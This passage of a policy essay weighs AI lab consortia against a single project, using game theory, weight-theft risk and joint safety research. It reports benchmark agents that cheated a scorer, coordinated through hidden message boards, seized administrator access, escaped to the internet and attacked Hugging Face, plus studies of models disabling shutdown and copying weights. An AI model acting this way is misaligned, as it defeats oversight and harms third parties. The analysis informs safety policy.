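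The number of labs is a poor measure of how well they protect against the failure of one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a group of models is. Bengio wants the labs to pursue diverse approaches independently but also to share advances in capability, and sharing methods is likely to make their models more alike. The network could reduce this problem by exchanging test results and warnings freely while requiring some labs to train their models in deliberately different ways. Those labs might then fall behind, which would weaken the balance that sharing is supposed to maintain.

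### When attack is easier than defence

Good AIs might be as capable as a rogue one and still fail to stop it. Bengio himself mentions bioweapons made with the help of AI. An attacker would need to release a pathogen in only one place, while defenders would have to detect the pathogen, develop a treatment or vaccine, and manufacture and deliver it to billions of people. A very capable AI might design a vaccine in a day, but manufacturing and delivering it would take much longer.

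Attackers have less of an advantage in computer security. OpenAI points out that a group of agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfectly configured system. However, defenders can use similar agents to search their own systems first, and can change those systems more easily than an attacker can. Containment might therefore work well against cyberattacks and badly against pathogens. If rogue AIs were equally likely to use either, and defenders contained 90% of the cyberattacks but only 20% of the biological ones, they would contain 55% of attacks on average, which is too low for three labs to be safer than one in the example above.

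The good AIs must also be willing to act against another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all the models it tested, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Chinese developers, took steps to protect another model although nobody had given them that goal. They introduced errors into their work, disabled shutdown processes and copied model weights out of their systems. Protecting another model in an experiment is very different from helping it attack people, but a consortium would still need to test whether its defensive AIs would shut down a model similar to themselves.

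### The least cautious lab decides

Several labs can cause a disaster even if all of them are well-intentioned and none of their models goes rogue. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. Each member estimates whether an action would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, most members may see this, but a single member who is too optimistic can still take it.

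In the model, the action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* members estimates *V* with a random error. If *V* is negative, each member has some chance *p* of wrongly thinking it positive, and the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, *p* is about 0.16. The chance of a mistaken action is then 16% with one member, 40% with three and about 50% with four.

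The action could be training a risky model, releasing it or publishing a dangerous discovery. Bostrom and colleagues give an example of publication. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

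One remedy is for each member to be more cautious because others could also act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about the likely values, each member of a group of four should act only if their estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. In a group of two, the threshold is 0.54 standard deviations. Sharing evidence also helps, but people who have seen the same evidence often still disagree, and some evidence is too dangerous to share.

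A consortium could instead require a vote. If three labs each had the same 16% chance of error, and their errors were independent, a majority would wrongly approve a harmful action only about 7% of the time, compared with 16% for a single lab deciding alone. Requiring unanimity would prevent even more mistaken actions, but Bostrom and colleagues show that the curse then works in reverse, because one overly pessimistic member can block something beneficial. For example, if all the members had to agree before using their AIs against a rogue system, one hesitant lab could leave everyone undefended.

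Companies might adopt capability checkpoints after Amodei's September essay. A model's test results would then trigger a halt, so the decision to stop would depend less on each lab's optimism. Neither voting nor checkpoints would restrain labs that had not joined, and a few careless outsiders could undo much of the benefit.

### Theft of model weights

Containment helps little once a thief has copied a model's weights. If each of three labs independently had a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 14%. A single project would therefore be safer from theft even if its risk were 10%, twice that of each lab.

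Forethought thinks a single Western project would probably be harder to steal from, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money for security than any one of several smaller projects, and probably access to the government's best protection.

But the single project would be a more tempting target. Forethought expects that it might attract more serious attacks, and attract them earlier, leaving less time to prepare. A very large project could be more exposed than several smaller ones, because every employee and building is a possible way in. Governments could also provide strong security for several labs or require it of them. Forethought therefore reached no overall verdict on theft.

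Whether a single project would better protect model weights from theft probably depends on who is trying to steal them. Forethought argues that merging the projects is more likely to keep the weights from less capable groups than from China, which has the resources for a sophisticated attack and would have an even stronger motive to carry one out if they merged. A single project should therefore appeal more to people mainly worried about terrorists than to people mainly worried about Chinese espionage.

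How much a thief could learn from one lab would depend on what the labs shared. In Bengio's network, the least secure lab might hold research from all the others, so a break-in there could expose much of the network's knowledge. The network would need a minimum security standard for all its labs, and perhaps a rule that labs share their findings but not their weights. Under the companies' 2026 proposals, most research would stay inside each company, so a theft from one would reveal much less about the others.

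### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack is a partial test of the redundancy argument, because an outside organisation had to deal with AI that had escaped its developer's control.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. It had disabled some safeguards so that the agents being tested would show their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared package store called Artifactory. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had remained unsolved by any model, and agents stuck on these tasks often looked for ways to cheat.

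OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes in Artifactory, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. It took the system offline, repaired it and resumed its cyber tests two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

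The agents built a new message board on 8 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. They went from a single process to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

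The damage was limited. According to a later Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected to cybersecurity benchmarks.

Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew about it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), its monitoring system used AI to separate important signals from routine security data. The company removed the intruders, closed the flaws they had used and reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

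OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own systems. It connected these agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is misleading, since the alert came six days after the break-in ended and concerned different targets.

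### What the incident reveals about outside detection

Hugging Face's success is good evidence that an independent organisation can catch what a developer misses. The company had its own monitoring and a strong reason to act on what it found. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks, but they were also trying to keep a research programme running.

However, Hugging Face was the victim, not another lab watching OpenAI. While the agents were active only inside OpenAI's systems, other labs in a consortium would not have known about them unless OpenAI had reported the events of May and June or admitted outside evaluators. Even then, they might have misjudged the danger, as OpenAI's staff did.

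The incident provides even less evidence about containment. The agents were trying to pass a test, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A rogue AI trying to survive would probably hide better and copy itself. Hugging Face deserves credit for stopping the intrusion, but it may also have been lucky. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine, and the attack subsided afterwards.

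Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. This suggests that a defender does not always need AI as capable as the attacker's. The episode also shows that similar safeguards at several companies can block a defender at the same time. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access as a trusted defender after the attack. A consortium could agree in advance on how to give such access.

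The problem was probably not unique to OpenAI. METR notes reports of other companies' agents using improvised message boards, and OpenAI writes that all current frontier language models sometimes cheat to earn a reward in training. Shared equipment can also spread problems from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator control. If the labs in Bengio's network pooled their computing resources, one compromised system could give a rogue AI a way into several labs.

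Detecting the attack was also easier than explaining it. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, which had about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Even METR had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and its agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation. METR has since called for investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

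METR also had to rely heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed. A consortium could reduce this problem by having another lab's model do the analysis, though the research on correlated errors suggests that the second model might make some of the same mistakes.

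A similar failure in Bengio's network could cross national borders. Schneier thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Hugging Face could not identify the source of the attack for a week after it ended. If a rogue AI from one country's lab attacked another country during a tense period, the victim might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack and retaliate. The labs would need a fast, trusted way to tell each other that one of their models had escaped, and this would work only if the responsible lab had noticed the escape.

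## What labs gain by pooling safety research

A consortium could let labs jointly fund safety research that none of them would fund alone. Bengio's network would pool both safety research and advances in capability. The companies' 2026 proposals would mainly share standards and warnings, although rival labs already exchange some safety work in other ways.

### Why each lab spends too little

Suppose a research result would cost 10 to produce and be worth 6 to each of four labs. A lab that paid for it alone would lose 4, so none would do it. If the four split the cost, each would pay 2.5 for something worth 6, a net gain of 3.5.

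Economists call a published safety research result a public good, because one lab can use it without leaving less for the others, and nobody can easily stop others from using it. A lab could keep its result secret, but then other labs might duplicate the work. Suppose a result costs 10 to produce and is worth 12 to each of four labs. All four might produce it separately, spending 40 in total instead of 10.

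Splitting the cost is not stable either, because every lab would prefer to be the one that doesn't pay. If only three labs pay, each still gains 2.67, while the fourth gets the full 6 for nothing.

Felstead (2025) treats safety as a collective-action problem in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. He argues that fierce competition further distorts the trade-offs, even at companies that have publicly promised to develop AI responsibly.

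A consortium would correct only part of the shortfall in safety research. If a project cost 10 and were worth 2 to each of four labs, together they would value it at 8 and refuse to fund it, even if it would spare the rest of the world a loss of 100. Research like that needs public money or a law that makes the labs pay.

### What labs can pool

| What labs pool | What the other labs gain | What the lab that shares it risks |
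|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Ready-made tests, and results they can compare | Rivals may train their models to pass the tests |
| Incident reports | A chance to fix the same fault before it does harm | Embarrassment, lawsuits or attention from regulators |
| Threat intelligence | Signs of a wider attack that no single company would recognise | Clues about its customers and weak points |
| Access to models | Experience of how another lab's models fail | Rivals may learn how to copy or beat its model |
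| Computing power | Safety experiments that smaller labs could not afford | Fewer chips for its own research and products |
| Staff | Practical knowledge that papers leave out | Its trade secrets may leave with its people |

AI labs have mainly pooled test methods and threat intelligence, which are easy to share. They have done much less to pool chips or staff.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the most established channel for this kind of exchange. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and clearly intends to contribute, according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

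In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. They keep the contents confidential. The update gives no count of the warnings and no example of a harm they prevented, so outsiders cannot judge how much the exchange has achieved.

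The Forum is also small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which would pay about seven of the entry-level salaries that Karpf says Anthropic advertises. It also manages a separate $12 million AI Safety Fund, which four of the companies and several philanthropists financed. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025.

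One grant helped SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can solve practical problems in virology lab work. This is close to the invented example, since safety teams at any lab can use the test and none had to pay for it alone. Another grant recipient wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. In December 2025 it was still withholding them while it reviewed whether they could help an attacker.

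In 2026 the Forum also produced a common scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities, which it describes in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Without one, two labs might rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on less dangerous jailbreaks. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give similar scores, and is inviting public comments until 21 December.

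The Forum's members have made little progress against distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese labs have done this to US models on a large scale, and each US company sees only the part of a campaign that reaches its own systems. Companies could recognise these campaigns more easily by comparing account details, network origins and coded fingerprints of the prompts. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

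### Rival labs testing each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for dangerous behaviour. Each lab ran its internal tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some external filters that would have blocked the tests.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played the user in thousands of long conversations with four OpenAI models and two Claude models. A second Claude model then scored the results, usually blind to which model it was judging.

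OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events, often after only a simple request. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning they flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made up more answers. In one test, Claude Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to extract a password and reasoned that it should not reveal it, but then printed the password while explaining why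 the request had failed.

Both labs used the ordinary developer interface, so neither handed over model weights. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and OpenAI had not yet made GPT-5 available. An exercise like this could easily fail to detect the kind of secret loyalty that black-box audits already miss.

The labs mostly learned that their own tests already focused on the right problems. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its research priorities, although some scenarios, including those on whistleblowing, went beyond its usual emphasis. Confirmation by a competitor is still useful because a competitor has little reason to be lenient.

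The cooperation was fragile. On 1 August, before the labs had published their results, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI's engineers were using Anthropic's coding tool to test GPT-5. OpenAI said it had used the access for standard benchmarking and safety improvements. The dispute shows that safety testing can be hard to distinguish from studying a competitor's product.

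Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini hoped joint safety tests would become a "regular practice", according to iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests*. But Bowman and colleagues expect them to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because they take a lot of organising, and think it may be more practical for labs to publish their tests for anyone to use. Publishing tests would not require a consortium, but a developer could train its models to pass them, so labs would still have a reason to exchange some tests privately.

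### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company gave access to the model to 11 launch partners, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

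The partners agreed to share information and best practices with each other as far as they could. Anthropic kept the weights, did not release the model to the public and withheld the details of flaws until developers had fixed them. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would later let it prove what it had known.

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Fixing them was much slower. Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated high or critical, and found that 91% were real and 62% were confirmed as high or critical. But developers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked it to report more slowly because they could not keep up.

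Sharing a tool that finds flaws achieves much less if nobody also shares the work of fixing them. Five months after the launch, the security firm VulnCheck counted 202 fixes out of 26,153 findings of all severities, or 0.8%. That figure understates the developers' pace because only about a tenth of the findings had reached them, but they had fixed only about 8% of those.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier finds something "fishy" in the data and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but independent auditors could still check the totals in confidence.

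Anthropic alone owned Glasswing's model and decided who could use it, and OpenAI was not among the partners. Glasswing is therefore not a consortium of labs as Bengio's network would be. It may help defend against attackers, but it does nothing to reduce single-developer control.

### Joint papers and the cryptography statement

Researchers at rival labs also write papers together, usually without sharing anything secret. For example, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme worked with researchers at Thinking Machines Lab to study model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its models to behave. They generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model must choose between competing principles. Anthropic reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, as did different models from the same company.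 The researchers used the exercise to find contradictions and ambiguities in a specification.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks, and overcame most of them more than 90% of the time. Such results help every lab that might have relied on the defences, but give no lab much of a commercial advantage.

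The two labs were much more guarded about cryptography, the mathematics that protects data online. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet. In the joint statement, published by OpenAI, they said the public faced no immediate threat. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and planned to move their own systems to newer standards by the middle of 2027. They did not name the affected methods, explain how they had found the weaknesses or give exact dates.

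Anthropic had been much more open in July, when it published two other cryptographic attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), but neither affected any system in use.

The labs evidently coordinated what to disclose, but the statement mentions no exchange of methods, and they may have duplicated the work behind some discoveries. Duplication has some value here, since a second discovery helps confirm the first and is evidence that others could make it too. The labs also shared an interest in continuing this research. The National Security Agency had reportedly asked both to suspend it, but they appeared to be carrying on, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

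### Evidence from Sematech

These efforts are too recent to show whether pooling changes how much labs spend on safety. An older example is Sematech, a research consortium of US chipmakers. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 because they were losing market share to Japanese competitors. They paid dues based on their semiconductor sales and lent engineers to a joint research centre in Austin, Texas. The US Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget, until 1996. The members worked together on manufacturing methods and equipment but still competed to design and sell chips.

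*High-tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared the research spending of members and non-members before and after the start of Sematech, a consortium of US chipmakers. It estimated that Sematech led members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9%. This suggests that the consortium mainly saved members from duplicating each other's work, since their spending should have risen if it had mainly committed them to research they would otherwise have neglected.

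In the invented example, pooling raises spending from 0 to 10 if the result is worth 6 to each lab, but cuts it from 40 to 10 if the result is worth 12. The labs are better off in both cases. A fall in spending therefore does not prove that a consortium has failed, nor does it prove that the members got the same amount of research for less money.

AI labs might respond to a consortium by cutting their own safety teams and spending the savings on building more capable models. An agreement could prevent this by setting a minimum for each member's own safety spending. Irwin and Klenow's finding also weakens the argument for subsidising research that saves companies money, since companies already have a reason to pay for it. Public money would do more good funding safety research that mainly protects people outside the labs.

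The comparison with Sematech is limited because chipmakers can measure whether a new process produces fewer faulty chips, while AI labs have no equally reliable measure of whether a model is safe. The labs would therefore find it harder to tell whether their joint research was worth the money.

### Safety findings that raise capability

Some safety research also makes models more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, began partly as a way to align them with what people want, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. If labs share a discovery like this, all of them may advance faster.

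Labs are less willing to share research that has commercial value. Suppose a result costs 10 to produce and is worth 6 to a lab for safety, plus another 5 in earnings if competitors do not have it. The lab would fund the research alone, because the result is worth 11 to it, but would lose the extra 5 by sharing it. Labs are therefore likely to fund research that also improves their products and keep it to themselves. A consortium would add most by funding work with little commercial value, such as tests for dangerous abilities.

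Labs can also share different findings with different people. In March 2025 the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three levels: public, restricted to trusted experts, and private to the company. This would reduce the danger of sharing, but someone would have to decide each finding's level before knowing all its uses.

The risk is greater in Bengio's network, where labs would deliberately share capability advances, than under the companies' 2026 proposals. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues propose would also have to decide which findings were safe to publish.

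### Fewer independent approaches

Pooling could also lead labs to work on the same ideas. Suppose four labs each try a different approach to alignment, and each approach independently has a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If the labs instead put all their money into one approach and raised its chance to 50%, they would be less likely to succeed.

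This is a strong argument against a single research programme, but not against sharing tests and results. Bowman and colleagues point out that no team can explore every useful way to design a test. By exchanging tests, labs can expose each model to a wider variety of situations while pursuing their own approaches to alignment.

But a shared test can give every lab the same blind spot. If the Forum's scale underrated a certain kind of jailbreak, all six members might neglect it. Labs already tend to make correlated mistakes, so they would benefit from keeping some tests of their own.

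### Companies left outside

Members of a group can gain an advantage over companies outside it. Madhavi Singh argues in the competition-policy publication ProMarket that Glasswing let powerful companies secure their products before their rivals could. For example, Google could use the model to protect its browser, and the security firm CrowdStrike was a partner while smaller competitors were not. Singh also found it unclear how Anthropic chose the members.

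Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, makes a related objection to the leading labs' calls for stricter safety. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), he argues that these labs could preserve their lead by setting the rules for everyone else.

Anthropic has since widened access. It added about 150 organisations in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it let qualifying security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. The browser example is also weaker than it first seemed, because Mozilla, which makes a rival browser, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member frontier companies.

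Some delay is hard to avoid, since a model that is open to every defender is also open to attackers. Leaving the choice of defenders to the company that sells the model is harder to justify. Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work. Such a body could publish its admission criteria and set a date by which outsiders would get access.

### Members that take more than they give

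A member could also collect everyone else's warnings and findings while contributing almost nothing. The Forum requires companies to intend to contribute, but its information-sharing agreement is voluntary, and outsiders cannot see what each member provides.

Companies also differ greatly in how much safety research they can contribute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which belongs to the Forum. If these companies joined, they might receive more research than they contributed. But weak safety at any lab can harm people everywhere, so the other members might still benefit from helping them.

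A consortium could share warnings more widely than research. A warning about a dangerous flaw takes little effort to pass on, so members could send it to every developer they trust to use it responsibly. For expensive research, the consortium could charge members dues based on revenue, much as Sematech based its dues on sales, and give the results only to labs that pay.

In the invented example, three labs could pay for the result and refuse to give it to the fourth. The fourth would then get nothing by staying out, but would gain 3.5 by joining and paying its share of 2.5. This gives it a good reason to pay, but if it refuses, the others must either give it the result for free or let it train its models without the protection.

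## Competitive pressure and the incentive to break the agreement

If one lab breaks an agreement to develop AI cautiously, the other members could lose the race to it, a more serious loss than the money they lose when a lab uses shared research without paying for it. A lab gains most from breaking such an agreement when everyone else keeps it, so the agreement may collapse even if every member would prefer to go slowly. The companies' 2026 proposals are more exposed to this problem than Bengio's network because they ask competing firms to hold back their own products.

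### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs are racing to build AGI. The winner gets a prize worth 100, and nobody gets anything if there is a disaster. Each lab can be cautious or fast.

Suppose two labs are competing to win a prize worth 100, and a disaster would leave both with nothing. If both are cautious, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 5%, so each can expect 0.5 × 0.95 × 100 = 47.5. If both are fast, the risk is 30% and each can expect 35. If only one is fast, it wins 90% of the time and the risk is 20%. The fast lab can then expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, and the cautious one only 8.

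| What a lab expects to get | If its rival is cautious | If its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| By being cautious | 47.5 | 8 |
| By being fast | 72 | 35 |

Each lab does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and have an expected payoff of 35, although both would prefer the 47.5 they could expect if both were cautious. The risk of disaster is also six times as high. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to be cautious does not change the payoffs or the risks.

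The result depends on how much speed helps. If a fast lab beat a cautious one only 55% of the time, its expected payoff would be 44, and both labs would do better to be cautious.

### More teams and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams, *n*. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.6 would run a 40% risk of disaster.

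A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. When *μ*, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, is high, skill largely decides the race and teams gain little by taking risks.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the change only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses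 full safety. More teams or more enmity therefore lead to less caution.

The table applies the model's formulas to *μ* = 1.

| Chance of disaster | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team knows any capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team knows them all | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

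Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams take risks when they learn that they need to do so to win. A team that knows only its own capability cuts back on safety if it is weak. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader cuts back on safety if the runner-up is close behind.

Adding teams can reduce the danger if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because a larger field makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team will win. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

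This complicates the case for a consortium whose members would show each other their progress. In the table, the risk rises from 50% to 67% when two completely hostile teams reveal their capabilities. If revealing them also halved the teams' enmity, the risk would instead fall to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging could reduce enmity, and that friendlier teams might agree to be more cautious than the race would otherwise allow.

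The leading labs already know a lot about each other and are not friendly. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Altman told staff to speed up a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. This shows how strongly news of a rival can affect a lab's schedule, though it does not show that OpenAI cut its safety work. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the deep split between the two companies for a race towards increasingly powerful models.

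### What would make caution pay

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Four of these correspond to numbers in the two-lab game.

| Condition | What it means | Change in the game |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab expects the other to be cautious | None of the numbers change |
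| Shared upside | Mutual caution is worth more | Raise the 47.5 |
| Low exposure | A cautious lab loses less if its rival races | Raise the 8 |
| Low advantage | A lab gains less by racing against a cautious rival | Lower the 72 |
| Shared downside | A race between both is worth less | Lower the 35 |

Trust is not enough in this game. A lab that was certain its rival would be cautious would still do better by racing.

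The labs could agree that the winner will give the loser a share, *x*, of the prize. If both labs make the same choice, each still expects 47.5 or 35, because each is equally likely to give or receive the share. A lab that races against a cautious rival would now expect 72 − 64*x*, and the rival would expect 8 + 64*x*.

Mutual caution becomes stable when 72 − 64*x* falls to 47.5, at a share of about 38%. Caution becomes the best choice whatever the other lab does when 8 + 64*x* reaches 35, at about 42%. Between these shares, a lab's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be cautious. At 40%, a lab should be cautious only if it thinks that chance is at least 56%.

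Those are very large transfers between competitors, and although a winner can hand over profits, it may be unable or unwilling to share political influence or control of the technology. None of the companies' 2026 proposals includes profit-sharing. Bengio's labs would have less to compete over, since they would be non-profits and pass useful discoveries to others. Bostrom's proposal for worldwide share ownership might also reduce the incentive to race if the same people owned shares in all the companies, though founders with most of the votes could still want their own company to win.

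Repeated races make cooperation easier, because a lab can punish a cheater by going fast in every later round. In the two-lab game without sharing, this threat is enough to deter cheating if each lab weights the next round at least (72 − 47.5) / (72 − 35), or about 66%, as heavily as the present one. This calculation ignores the chance that a disaster ends the series. The threat won't deter a lab that expects to win so decisively that there will be no next round. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a one-round game.

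Another argument is that being first may matter less than companies think. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many industries they have done better than the pioneers. If that holds for AI, labs have less reason to cut back on safety to finish first.

### A consortium that shares its models

In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) models a race with no finish line. At each step, every developer (a company or a state) chooses whether to cooperate, how much computing power to devote to AGI and whether to share what it knows. Shared knowledge benefits everyone, but a rival's progress makes a developer less secure. Audits catch 80% of the cheating they examine, and a new developer joins about once every 20 steps.

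Young concludes that full cooperation can last if shared knowledge is valuable enough, verification is affordable and punishments are credible. These conditions are in some tension because the same number in the model represents both the severity of punishment and the harm done by a rival's progress. That number has to be high enough to deter cheating but low enough that developers still gain by sharing, which is possible only if shared knowledge is worth clearly more than private advances.

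Young also puts the chance that a member defects at no more than 1 / (1 + *pξτ*), where *p* is how often audits take place, *ξ* is the severity of the penalty and *τ* is the time until the next agreed milestone. This limit is 50% when the three multiply to 1 and 10% when they multiply to 9.

These percentages are not reliable forecasts. Young justifies the formula by intuition rather than deriving it. The argument that cooperation can last relies on a theorem that assumes players can observe each other perfectly, but the model's audits miss a fifth of the cheating. The model is more useful as a list of things that would have to go right.

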